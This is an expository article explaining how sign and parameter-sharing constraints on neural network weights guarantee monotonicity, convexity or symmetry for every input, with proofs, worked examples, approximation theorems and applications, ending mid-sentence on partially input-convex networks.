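# Weight constraints that guarantee monotonicity, convexity or equivariance on every input

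## How a pattern in the weights can fix behaviour on every input

An artificial neural network is a function that turns input numbers into an output through a sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. Training sets the numbers inside the network, called its parameters, by repeatedly adjusting them against example data. Most of what we know about a trained network therefore comes from running it on examples and measuring its error.

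Constraining certain parameters to be non-negative or equal to one another can guarantee a few properties for every possible input, whatever the training data. The proofs use fairly elementary algebra. Non-negative parameters can ensure that the output never falls when an input rises. A looser version of this sign rule makes the function convex, so its graph never bends downwards. Equal parameters can make the function respect a symmetry, such as giving the same output regardless of the order of the inputs.

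### A network small enough to compute by hand

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function σ. A very common activation is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. In a feed-forward network the neurons sit in layers, and each layer reads only from the layer before it. Starting from h₀ = x, the input, the network computes

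hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for each layer k in turn,

where the matrix Wₖ holds the weights of layer k and the vector bₖ its biases. The layers that apply an activation are the hidden layers. The output is a plain weighted sum of the last hidden layer, plus a bias.

Here is a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of two neurons, u and v:

u = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 3)

v = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 3)

f = u + v

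For the input (1, 2), u is 1 and v is 2, so the output is 3. Raising the first input to 2 makes both neurons 3 and the output 6. Swapping the original inputs to (2, 1) makes u 2 and v 1, so the output is again 3. At (0, 0), both sums are negative, so the output is 0.

The output of this network never falls when an input rises, its graph never bends downwards, and swapping the inputs never changes the result. These properties hold for every input, not only the four points just computed, because no weight is negative and the second neuron has the first neuron's weights, 2 and 1, in reverse order. The biases are negative, but that doesn't break any of the three properties.

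Changing a single weight, so that f = −2u + v, breaks all three properties. The function is no longer monotone, because raising the input from (1, 2) to (2, 2) lowers the output from 0 to −3. Swapping the coordinates of (1, 2) now changes the output from 0 to −3. The function is also no longer convex, because its output at (1, 1), the midpoint between (0, 0) and (2, 2), is 0, which is above −1.5, the average of the outputs at those two points.

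From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers, so the example has depth one. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) and the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) also count depth this way. The survey notes that many authors include the output layer and would call the example a 2-layer network. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) includes it, so its depth-4 networks have three hidden layers.

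### Monotone, convex, equivariant, invariant

A function f is *monotone* if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever every coordinate of x is at most the matching coordinate of y. For example, if two credit applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more should not get a lower score. Mikulincer and Reichman mention house prices, which typically rise with the size of the house. Often the requirement applies to only some inputs, so *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) defines monotonicity separately for each input. An input that should lower the output, such as existing debt, needs no separate theory, because reversing its sign gives an input that should raise the output.

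A function is *convex* if

f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y)

for all x and y and every t between 0 and 1. In words, the graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Income tax with rising marginal rates is an everyday case: earning 20,000 one year and 60,000 the next costs at least as much tax as earning 40,000 twice. Convex functions need not be monotone. The distance to one's front door is convex in one's position, and it falls on the way home. Nor are monotone functions always convex, as the square root shows.

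A function f is *equivariant* to a transformation g, such as shifting a picture to the left or permuting a list, if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so that transforming the input transforms the output in a known, matching way. It is *invariant* if f(g·x) = f(x), the special case where the output does not change. *RotaTouille* (2025), a paper on rotation symmetry, illustrates both with image networks. Shifting a photograph shifts the network's internal feature maps by the same amount, which is useful for outlining an object, whereas the label "cat" should not depend on where the cat is. In the hand-made example above, swapping the inputs swaps u and v, so the hidden layer is equivariant and the sum u + v is invariant.

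### From one layer to the whole network

The proofs for all these properties have the same two steps. The first shows that a single layer has the property, and the second shows that feeding one such layer into another preserves it. The property therefore holds for any number of layers.

Non-negative weights and non-decreasing activations make a network monotone on every input. Suppose x ≤ y in every coordinate. A layer computes Wx + b and Wy + b, which differ by W(y − x) because the bias cancels. Each entry of this difference is a sum of products of non-negative numbers, so it cannot be negative. A non-decreasing activation keeps the order, so every neuron's output for y is at least its output for x. Those outputs are the inputs of the next layer, where the same reasoning applies. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this argument as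 a short induction for a network with one input, and Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove the result for any number of inputs and any biases. The argument also covers networks that apply the same layer repeatedly to a time series. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) restricts the repeated step to order-preserving updates, so the guarantee holds across time steps as well as layers.

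For symmetry the composition step fits on one line. If the layers φ₁ and φ₂ are both equivariant, then

φ₂(φ₁(g·x)) = φ₂(g·φ₁(x)) = g·φ₂(φ₁(x)).

This requires only that g act on the values between the layers in the same way whether they are treated as the output of φ₁ or as the input of φ₂ (Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos, *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, 2017). A network that should be invariant typically stacks equivariant layers and ends with an invariant step, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes. Adding u and v in the small example is such a step.

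Convexity is the awkward one, because a convex function of a convex function need not be convex. Both x² − 1 and z² are convex, but putting the first inside the second gives (x² − 1)², which is 0 at −1, 1 at 0 and 0 again at 1. It has a hump in the middle. The trouble is that z² falls as z rises towards zero. If the outer function F is non-decreasing as well as convex, and the inner function G is convex, then

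F(G(tx + (1 − t)y)) ≤ F(t·G(x) + (1 − t)·G(y)) ≤ t·F(G(x)) + (1 − t)·F(G(y)).

The left inequality uses the fact that F never falls, the right one that F is convex.

This extra condition explains which weights must be non-negative. Everything after the first weighted sum acts as an outer function, so it has to be non-decreasing, which requires non-negative weights on all connections that leave a hidden neuron. The first weighted sum acts directly on the input, so its weights can have any sign. *Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) proves that networks of this kind, usually called ICNNs, are convex. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues explain in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) that an ICNN can also have connections of either sign from the input straight to a later layer, because adding a linear function to a convex one leaves it convex. In the small example, changing the first neuron's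 weight from 2 to −2 would end monotonicity in x₁ but preserve convexity.

### Sufficient, necessary, and rich enough

The composition argument shows that the pattern implies the property for every input and every parameter setting that fits the pattern. Whether the pattern implies the property is easy to confuse with two other questions, for which the evidence supports different answers.

A network can have the property without having the weight pattern that guarantees it. The function −max(0, −x) uses two negative weights and still never falls as x rises, because the two minus signs cancel. For symmetry, *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) gives a deliberately trivial example in which one hidden neuron reads only x₁ and the output weight is 0. The output is always 0, so swapping x₁ and x₂ doesn't change it. But the swap changes the hidden value from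 max(0, x₁) to max(0, x₂), and no fixed linear operation on the first value gives the second for every input, so the hidden layer does not respect the symmetry. Bökman and Kahl use the term layerwise equivariance for the stronger condition that every layer, not just the whole network, respects the symmetry.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that a single layer is equivariant to exactly the permutations that preserve its tying pattern, provided that the activation is strictly monotone and parameters that are not tied together have different values. For convexity, Gagneux and colleagues show that any convex function computed by a ReLU network with one hidden layer can also be computed by an ICNN of the same size. This does not hold for two hidden layers. They give an example of a convex function that a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each computes using one negative weight between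 the hidden layers, but that no ICNN of that shape can compute. So a negative weight in a deep network is no evidence that its function isn't convex, and deciding whether an arbitrary network is convex is much harder than checking the signs of its weights.

The remaining question is whether networks with the pattern can approximate every function with the property. A family of networks is a universal approximator for a class of functions if, for each function f in the class, each bounded region (with its boundary) and each tolerance ε > 0, some network in the family stays within ε of f on the whole region. In 1989, Cybenko and others proved that unconstrained networks with one hidden layer are universal approximators for continuous functions, as Mukherjee and Talukdar recount. In 1993, Leshno and colleagues showed that any continuous activation function works unless it is a polynomial. These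 theorems guarantee that a suitable network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it.

The simplest construction in the survey shows how such proofs work. Suppose f is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and changes by at most C per unit of input. To approximate f to within ε, the construction cuts the interval into about C/ε equal steps and gives each step a neuron with the threshold activation, which outputs 1 once its input reaches zero and 0 before that. Each neuron switches on at the start of its step, and its output weight is the change in f since the previous step. The network's output is then a staircase that stays within ε of f. If f is monotone, all those changes are non-negative, so the network satisfies the sign pattern once the starting value is moved into the output bias. With one input and threshold activations, networks with this sign pattern can therefore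 approximate every monotone function of this kind as closely as required.

What such a network can approximate depends heavily on its activation. ReLU is convex as well as monotone, so a ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative is always convex. Mikulincer and Reichman note that such a network, however large, differs from the square root by at least 1/8 somewhere between 0 and 1. A convex function within c of the square root is at most c at 0 and at most 1 + c at 1, so it is at most 1/4 + c at 1/4. It must also be at least 1/2 − c there, because the square root of 1/4 is 1/2, so c ≥ 1/8. With threshold activations, Mikulincer and Reichman prove that three hidden layers are enough to approximate any continuous monotone function of any number of inputs. Gagneux and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that ICNNs can approximate every convex function on a bounded region, but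 the proof uses an unusual network with one neuron per layer and one layer for each flat piece of the approximation.

Wang and colleagues prove that networks with non-negative weights are not universal approximators, using a continuous version of "exclusive or" whose value is 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 1). A monotone network cannot decrease from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so it errs by at least 1/2 at one of those points. This result covers the class of all continuous functions, and a user who asked for monotonicity wants to rule out functions like this one. The network's inability to approximate the square root is a more serious limitation, because the square root is monotone.

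Requiring non-negative weights roughly removes a network's ability to subtract. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) shows how to split any ReLU network into two networks with non-negative weights, both monotone and convex, whose difference equals the original. The method applies the identity max(0, a − b) = max(a, b) − b layer by layer.

### Guarantees, tests and penalties

The usual evidence about a network is statistical. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* sets out the standard assumption that the training examples and all future inputs are independent draws from one data distribution, and it defines good performance as a low average error under that distribution. If next year's loan applicants differ from last year's, the assumption fails and the error estimate is no longer justified. Even when the assumption holds, a network with a low average error can make large errors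 on rare inputs.

The composition argument assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs. It holds for any two inputs, or for any input and its transformed copy, so it covers unusual and adversarial inputs as well as ordinary ones. Training cannot break the property either, provided that every parameter setting it can reach fits the pattern. The property is then guaranteed by construction. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, for example, meets this condition by letting training adjust unrestricted numbers and using their squares as the weights.

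Such a guarantee covers only the property itself. A constant function is monotone, convex and invariant, but it is useless as a credit score because it gives every applicant the same value. The proofs also treat weights, inputs and intermediate results as exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds them.

The alternative is a soft constraint, which encourages the property during training but doesn't guarantee it. For monotonicity, the training objective usually includes a penalty at each sample point where the function's slope is negative. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) tested how well this works on a small problem. They fitted a rising function of one variable to 100 noisy observations whose underlying curve dips slightly in the middle. They enforced the constraint at 200 points, checked the result at 10,000, and repeated the procedure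 from 100 random starts.

| Method | Runs with no violation found | Average error on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 of 100 | 0.078 |
| Penalty | 2 of 100 | 0.092 |
| Augmented Lagrangian (a penalty with adaptive weights) | 73 of 100 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variable (their own soft method) | 100 of 100 | 0.096 |
| Sign-constrained monotone network | 100 of 100 | 0.085 |

The penalty cut the share of checked points with a negative slope from about 24% to 0.6%, and the remaining violations were tiny. But it almost never removed every violation. Wiedemann and colleagues explain that the penalty at a point is zero once the slope there is positive, so further fitting to the data can push the slope back below zero. When they used a more flexible network and a fixed set of points, the penalty vanished at those points while violations persisted between them.

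The sign-constrained network and the slack-variable method both score 100 out of 100 in the table, but only the first has a theorem guaranteeing that result. The slack-variable method, which trains a second network to supply a valid target for the slope, was checked at 10,000 points, and Wiedemann and colleagues say that nothing guarantees its behaviour between them. The gaps between points grow with the number of inputs. In their convexity test with four or five inputs, neither the penalty nor the slack variable produced a single run without violations, while the ICNN stayed convex throughout but had a worse fit. The main attraction of soft methods is their flexibility. With the more flexible network, the slack variable had a lower error than the sign-constrained network (0.071 against 0.081), and again no violations were found.

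The soft counterpart for symmetry is data augmentation, or training on rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed copies of the examples. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that augmentation works with any architecture and any group of transformations, and that AlphaFold 3, a large protein-structure model, uses it successfully. A model trained this way learns approximate equivariance. The architectures in the tutorial achieve exact equivariance by making every layer equivariant.

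## Proofs that non-negative weights give monotonicity

The previous section's argument for monotonicity is a proof by induction over the layers. If no value entering a layer decreases, then no value leaving it decreases, and neither does the final weighted sum. The proof doesn't use slopes, so it also covers discontinuous activations such as the threshold function.

Some networks also connect the input directly to later layers. *A Complement to Neural Networks for Anisotropic Inelasticity at Finite Strains* (2025), a paper on modelling materials, uses a monotone network of this kind. Its direct connections also need non-negative weights, because adding a decreasing linear function to an increasing function can make the sum decrease. An ICNN allows weights of either sign in these connections.

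### Following the paths through the network

The second proof uses calculus. A change in the input xᵢ reaches the output along many paths, each of which passes through one neuron in every hidden layer. For a network with L hidden layers, the chain rule gives

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths (product of the L + 1 weights on the path) × (product of the L activation slopes on the path).

A non-decreasing activation never has a negative slope, so if the weights are non-negative, every term in the chain-rule sum for the network's derivative is non-negative. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but a ReLU network's output is continuous and piecewise linear, so it never decreases if none of its pieces slopes downwards.

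*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The slope in an input is the sum, over the active neurons, of the weight from that input times the weight to the output. In the previous section's hand-made example, f = u + v, the slope in x₁ is 2 if only u is active, 1 if only v is active, 3 if both are and 0 if neither is.

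More generally, the formula shows that the network is monotone in xᵢ, whatever its biases, if the product of the weights along every path from xᵢ is non-negative. This is because the input and the biases affect only the activation slopes, which are never negative. Some weights can therefore be negative if every path from xᵢ contains an even number of negative weights, as in −max(0, −x).

A single pass over the weights, working backwards from the output, can record for each neuron whether any path from it to the output has a positive product of weights and whether any has a negative one. This avoids listing the paths individually, of which a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons has a million from each input.

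A network whose weights are all non-positive can pass the path test. Each path uses one weight from each of the L + 1 weight matrices, so the product of its weights is non-negative when L + 1 is even. Such a network is therefore non-decreasing in every input if it has one or three hidden layers, but non-increasing if it has two.

A network can fail the test and still be monotone. In the network 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), the path through the second neuron has a negative product, but the function's slope is 0, then 2, then 1, so it never decreases. The function isn't convex, because its slope drops from 2 to 1, so no ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute it.

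### Why ReLU with non-negative weights is always convex

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls non-negative weights the oldest and simplest way to make a neural network monotone and traces the method to Archer and Wang in 1993. A drawback is that ReLU activations make the whole network convex, by the composition rule from the previous section, because ReLU is convex as well as non-decreasing.

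The path formula illustrates this for a single input x. As x rises, no neuron's total falls, so a ReLU neuron that has switched on never switches off. Raising x can therefore add terms to the sum but not remove any, so the slope never decreases. Such a network can represent a cost that accelerates, but not a benefit that levels off.

In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto tested this on the function x + cos x, which never decreases but repeatedly flattens and steepens. A ReLU network with non-negative weights could not fit it with either 128 or 256 neurons per layer. A network with sigmoid activations, which level off at both ends, fit it but learned slowly.

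### From min-max networks to three hidden layers

Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, published a repair in 1997. The first layer computes linear functions of the input with non-negative weights and divides them into groups. Each group outputs the largest of its linear functions, and the network outputs the smallest of the group values:

f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ·x + bₖⱼ).

Maximum and minimum are both non-decreasing, so the induction proof still applies. The maximum lets the graph bend upwards and the minimum lets it bend downwards.

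To prove that these networks can approximate any monotone function m with bounded slopes, Sill lays a grid over the input region and gives each grid point s its own group. The group contains a constant function equal to m(s) and, for each input, a steeply rising function. Wherever an input exceeds its value at s by a full grid step, its steep function pushes the group's value above the maximum of m, so the group doesn't affect the minimum there. For any x in a grid cell with lowest corner s and highest corner t, the groups that can affect the minimum belong to grid points at or above s, so they output at least m(s). The group for t outputs exactly m(t), so the network's output lies between m(s) and m(t). Because m is monotone, m(x) lies between the same bounds, and a finer grid brings them closer together.

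The min-max network can be hard to train. For any one example, only one linear function in one group determines the output, so the others have a derivative of zero and their weights are not updated. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) reports that training often gets stuck for this reason, and replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth, strictly increasing versions.

In 2010 Daniels and Velikova returned to ordinary layers of neurons. They proved that networks with non-negative weights and d hidden layers can approximate any continuous monotone function of d inputs, as Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe state the theorem in *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021). The proof uses threshold activations. For one input, a staircase function with one hidden layer is enough. For more inputs, the construction is recursive and adds a hidden layer for each additional input, so it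 would need 28 hidden layers for a model with 28 inputs.

Mikulincer and Reichman reduce this to three hidden layers for any number of inputs. They show that a monotone threshold network can exactly fit any n data points whose labels respect the order of the inputs, using dn + 2n neurons. If the points form a single rising chain, two hidden layers and 2n neurons suffice. They leave open whether two hidden layers are always enough.

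Approximation then follows by the same argument as in Sill's proof. If the data points form a grid, the network equals the target at the lowest and highest corners of every cell. Because both functions are monotonic, their values throughout the cell lie between those two corner values. For a target whose slope is at most L, (d + 2)(L√d/ε)ᵈ neurons give an error of at most ε, a number that grows exponentially with d.

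### Building a step from ReLU and its reflection

Threshold activations make proofs easier but are useless for ordinary training, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Sigmoids have usable slopes, but a network of them has a bounded output, so it can't continue a rising trend beyond the data. Several groups therefore looked for ways to keep ReLU. Wang, Gao and Pajic (2020), in *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems*, combined ReLU with a version that takes a minimum instead of a maximum. In 2023 Runje and Shankaranarayana divided each layer's neurons among three activations: a convex one, its reflection and a bounded one. Their proof of universal approximation relied on the bounded activation and on Daniels and Velikova's theorem, so the number of layers it required still grew with the number of inputs.

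Sartor and colleagues prove that the convex activation and its reflection are enough. The point reflection of an activation σ is σ′(z) = −σ(−z), which turns its graph by 180 degrees about the origin. For ReLU this gives min(0, z), which rises up to zero and then stays flat. Both are non-decreasing, but ReLU is flat on the left and its reflection is flat on the right. Putting one inside the other produces a step:

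max(0, 1 + min(0, αx)).

For x ≥ 0 the inner minimum is 0, so the result is 1. For x ≤ −1/α the inner part is −1 or less, so the result is 0. In between, the function rises linearly. With α = 100, it is 0 at x = −0.01, one half at x = −0.005 and 1 from x = 0 onwards. All the weights are positive, and increasing α makes the rise as steep as desired.

Two layers could thus replace each threshold layer, which would turn Mikulincer and Reichman's three hidden layers into six. Sartor and colleagues avoid this doubling by proving directly that three hidden layers can fit any monotone data set if the layers' activations level off on alternating sides. Their proof covers many activations and uses weights that grow without limit. For ReLU, a simpler version of the same idea works with finite weights.

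Let the data points p₁, …, pₙ be numbered so that their labels satisfy y₁ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. If two labels are equal and one point lies below the other in every coordinate, the lower point comes first. Then no point lies at or below an earlier one.

1. The first hidden layer uses ReLU. For each point pᵢ and each coordinate, it has a neuron that measures how far x exceeds pᵢ in that coordinate, or gives 0 if it doesn't. The sum of these amounts, Sᵢ(x), is zero exactly when x ≤ pᵢ.
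2. The second uses the reflection and computes bᵢ(x) = min(0, λSᵢ(x) − 1). This is −1 at pᵢ itself, and for a large enough λ it is 0 at every later point.
3. The third uses ReLU again and computes cᵢ(x) = max(0, 1 + b₁(x) + … + bᵢ₋₁(x)). At pᵢ and all later points, every b in the sum is 0, so cᵢ is 1. At an earlier point pⱼ, the term bⱼ is −1 and no other term is positive, so cᵢ is 0.

The output is y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)c₂(x) + … + (yₙ − yₙ₋₁)cₙ(x). At pₖ only the first k − 1 increments are switched on, so the output is yₖ. Every increment is non-negative because the labels never decrease, so all the weights in the network are non-negative.

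For example, take p₁ = (0, 1), p₂ = (2, 0) and p₃ = (1, 2) with labels 0, 1 and 3. With λ = 1, the output is c₂ + 2c₃, and the neurons take these values:

| Point | b₁ | b₂ | c₂ | c₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Non-positive weights give the same result with plain ReLU in every layer. Changing the signs of the weights on both sides of a neuron is equivalent to reflecting its activation. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers and only non-positive weights, the signs of the four weight matrices can be flipped in pairs, the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The result is an equivalent network with non-negative weights whose activations are reflected ReLU, ReLU and reflected ReLU. These alternate, so the theorem applies. ReLU networks with non-positive weights can therefore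 approximate every continuous monotone function, whereas those with non-negative weights can approximate only convex ones. Sartor and colleagues leave open whether activations that level off on neither side, such as leaky ReLU, can also work.

### Keeping the signs during training

Ordinary training can make weights negative, so it needs a constraint to prevent this. One method, used in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, is to train an unrestricted number v and use v² as the weight. Sill uses eᵛ, which is always positive, and others use the absolute value or softplus, log(1 + eᵛ), a smooth approximation of ReLU. Clipping is a cruder method that resets any negative weight after every update, either to zero or to a small random number, as Wang, Gao and Pajic do.

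The non-negativity constraint has to cover every factor that multiplies a signal. Wang, Gao and Pajic added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network by factors learned in training. They deliberately left those factors unconstrained to soften the constraint, and their trained networks occasionally violated monotonicity. Sartor and colleagues point out that batch normalisation is monotone if softplus keeps its scaling factors positive, though they didn't test this.

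Non-negative weights also cause problems for standard initialization, which draws weights symmetrically around zero so that positive and negative contributions roughly cancel. When the weights are replaced by their absolute values, the contributions add up instead. In Sartor and colleagues' tests with 128 neurons per layer, the average gradient of a sigmoid network was only 0.0019 with four hidden layers and 0.00099 with ten. For a non-negative ReLU network, it rose from 3.54 to 3,311 over the same increase in depth. With non-positive weights, if all biases start at zero and the inputs are positive, the first ReLU layer outputs only zeros and the network cannot learn.

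Their solution leaves the weights unrestricted and lets the sign of each one choose its activation. A layer computes

W⁺σ(h) + W⁻σ(−h) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and h the previous layer's values. As h rises, σ(−h) never rises, and multiplying it by a negative weight reverses that direction. The layer is therefore monotone for every W. Its average gradient went from 0.010 with four hidden layers to 1.259 with ten, a much smaller change than in the non-negative ReLU network.

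Most applications need monotonicity in only some inputs. By the path test, only the paths that start at those inputs need to be constrained. Runje and Shankaranarayana's method gives each input an indicator, which is 1 if the output should rise with it, −1 if it should fall and 0 if either is allowed. The indicator fixes the signs of the first-layer weights, and all later weights are non-negative. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025) uses the indicator (1, −1) for a physical model in which internal energy rises with entropy and falls with volume. When some inputs are unconstrained, the guarantee covers only pairs of points that agree on all the unconstrained coordinates.

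### Monotonicity without sign constraints

Some constructions need no restriction on the signs at all. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019) train a network g whose output is never negative and treat it as the slope of the desired function:

f(x) = f(0) + ∫₀ˣ g(t) dt.

The integral of a non-negative function never decreases as its upper limit increases, so g can be any network whose last step makes its output non-negative. However, each prediction requires a numerical integration. Wang, Gao and Pajic also object that errors in g accumulate along the integral.

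Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) instead limit how steep a network can be. If training keeps every partial derivative of g between −λ and λ, then

f(x) = g(x) + λ(x₁ + … + x_d)

has partial derivatives between 0 and 2λ, so it is monotone. The constraint applies to the sizes of the weights and not to their signs. It does cap the steepness of f, so λ has to be large enough for the task. Sartor and colleagues add that the method depends on very specific activations.

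Liu and colleagues train an ordinary ReLU network with a penalty and then try to prove that it is monotone. They use mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method, to search for the smallest partial derivative anywhere in the input region. If that derivative is negative, they increase the penalty and train again. The search becomes impractical with around a thousand on-off variables, one for each neuron, so they split deep networks into pairs of layers and verify each pair separately.

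They also show why a quick inspection can't replace such a search. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending, they trained a network with a penalty on four of its 13 inputs. For one person in the data, separate plots for the four inputs all looked monotone, but a combination of lower values produced a higher score.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness, that is, proving that small changes to an input can't change the output too much. This check is unnecessary when the signs of a network's weights already guarantee monotonicity.

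### Exact output ranges from two evaluations

Suppose each input is known only to lie between a lower and an upper limit, so that the possible inputs form a box with lowest corner l and highest corner u. For a monotone function, every x in the box satisfies

f(l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(u).

The output attains both bounds, so two evaluations give its exact minimum and maximum, however many inputs there are. If the output decreases as some input increases, that input's lower and upper limits swap places.

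For f = u + v from the previous section, with both inputs between 0 and 2, the corners give the minimum and maximum outputs, 0 and 6. Checking the corners isn't enough for the altered network −2u + v, whose output ranges from −3 to 1.5, because its maximum occurs at (0.5, 2), which isn't a corner. A common way to bound a general network is to bound each neuron separately and combine the results. Here u and v each range from 0 to 3, which gives −6 to 3. This is twice the true width because it combines one neuron's maximum with the other's minimum, which never occur at the same input. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) makes the corresponding point that all the neurons in a monotone network reach their extremes at the same input, so the tightest approximation for each neuron is also the tightest for the whole network.

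Gauffriau and colleagues use corners to build a network that never underestimates a quantity such as a vehicle's braking distance. They assume that the true function g is itself monotone, and divide its inputs into boxes. In each box they train a monotone network N to output at least g(u) at the lowest corner l. For any x in the box,

N(x) ≥ N(l) ≥ g(u) ≥ g(x).

A finite number of checks thus covers every input. On a regular grid, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the input dimension, so the method is restricted to moderate dimensions and uses smaller boxes only where g changes quickly.

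### Safety certificates from monotone networks

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applied the same reasoning to systems that change over time. A rule F gives the system's next state from its current state x and an outside disturbance w. The task is to prove that the system never enters unsafe states, such as traffic densities that cause a jam.

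The standard tool is a barrier certificate, a function B with thresholds γ ≤ δ < η. B must be at most γ on every starting state and at least η on every unsafe state, and whenever B(x) ≤ δ, B must also be at most δ at the next state. B therefore starts at or below δ and stays there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. Checking these conditions for a general B and F means checking infinitely many states.

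Alavi and colleagues assume that F is monotone, as it is in many traffic and population models, and that raising any coordinate of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. They prove that such a system is safe if and only if it has a monotone certificate B, so searching only among monotone functions does not, in principle, rule out any safe system. They divide the states and disturbances into boxes and test only corners. If B is at most δ at the lowest corner of a box of states, it must also be at most δ at the state reached from the highest corner under the highest disturbance. Every other state in the box with B(x) ≤ δ moves to a point at or below that one, where a monotone B cannot be larger.

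Their *Max-Monotone Network* computes B. It takes the largest coordinate of the state and several maxima of non-negative linear functions like those in Sill's groups. It passes each number through its own small monotone network and outputs the smallest result. Sill's network is a special case of this design, and both can approximate the same class of functions. The training loss is zero exactly when all the corner conditions hold, so a loss of zero proves that the system is safe.

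In a population model with two variables, the method needed 9 simulator queries, while two earlier methods needed 1,000 and a million. With 100 variables it needed 107 queries and about 10 seconds. One of the earlier methods hadn't converged after 12 hours, and the other ran out of memory. The largest test was a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators laid out like a power grid, which took 13,666 queries and 13 minutes.

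These figures depend on a division into few boxes. The theorem that queries grow only in proportion to the number of variables assumes that the number of boxes stays fixed as variables are added. Training may also fail to reach zero loss, which leaves safety undecided. A loss of zero proves safety only if F is known to be monotone, and this has to come from knowledge of the system because the simulator queries don't test it.

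*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), a companion paper by the same three researchers, relaxes this last requirement. It covers systems that need not be monotone as a whole but have monotone parts, such as gene networks in which some genes suppress others. The researchers train a monotone network for each part using corner samples, and combine the results through a separate condition on how the parts are connected.

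## Proofs that input-convex networks are convex

A convex function may fall as well as rise, so an input-convex network (ICNN) needs fewer sign constraints than a monotone one. Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced these networks in *Input Convex Neural Networks*. With L hidden layers, the network computes

h₁ = σ(V₁x + b₁)

hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + Vₖx + bₖ) for k = 2, …, L

f(x) = w·h_L + v·x + b.

The weights on hidden values, W₂ to W_L and w, must be non-negative, while V₁ to V_L, v and the biases can take any real value. The activation σ must be convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU is.

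The proof uses two rules. The first is the composition rule from the opening section, that a convex non-decreasing function of a convex function is convex. The second is that a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, because multiplying each function's convexity inequality by its weight and adding the results gives the convexity inequality for the sum.

The total entering each neuron of the first hidden layer is linear in x, so it is convex, and the activation keeps it convex. In every later layer, the total is a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights, plus a linear function, so it is also convex, and the activation again keeps it convex. The output is another sum of this kind, so it is convex in the input. It is not convex in the weights, so training is still a non-convex problem.

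### Why the input weights are free

The larger of two numbers is a convex function that an ICNN computes with a single hidden neuron:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

A network with one ReLU neuron and a direct connection from x₂ to the output can compute max(x₁, x₂) as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. If x₁ is larger, the neuron outputs x₁ − x₂, and adding x₂ gives x₁. Otherwise the neuron outputs zero, and x₂ remains. The first-layer weights here are 1 and −1. Direct connections can have negative weights too, as in |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x.

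The negative first-layer weight is necessary. Although the maximum never falls when an input rises, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that ReLU networks with only non-negative weights cannot approximate it. In such a network, raising x₂ never switches a neuron off, so it never reduces the slope in x₁. Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 must therefore raise the output at least as much when x₂ = 1 as when x₂ = 0. But the same move raises the maximum by 0 when x₂ = 1 and by 1 when x₂ = 0.

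The direct connections matter because an ICNN's hidden neurons can't easily carry the input forward. An ordinary network can do this with x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but an ICNN can't subtract one hidden value from another.

### Convex in some inputs only

Many applications need convexity only in the inputs that someone will later optimise. Amos, Xu and Kolter therefore split the input into a part x, in which the function must be convex, and a context c, in which it can have any shape. An ordinary network processes c and produces hidden values uₖ. The other layers compute

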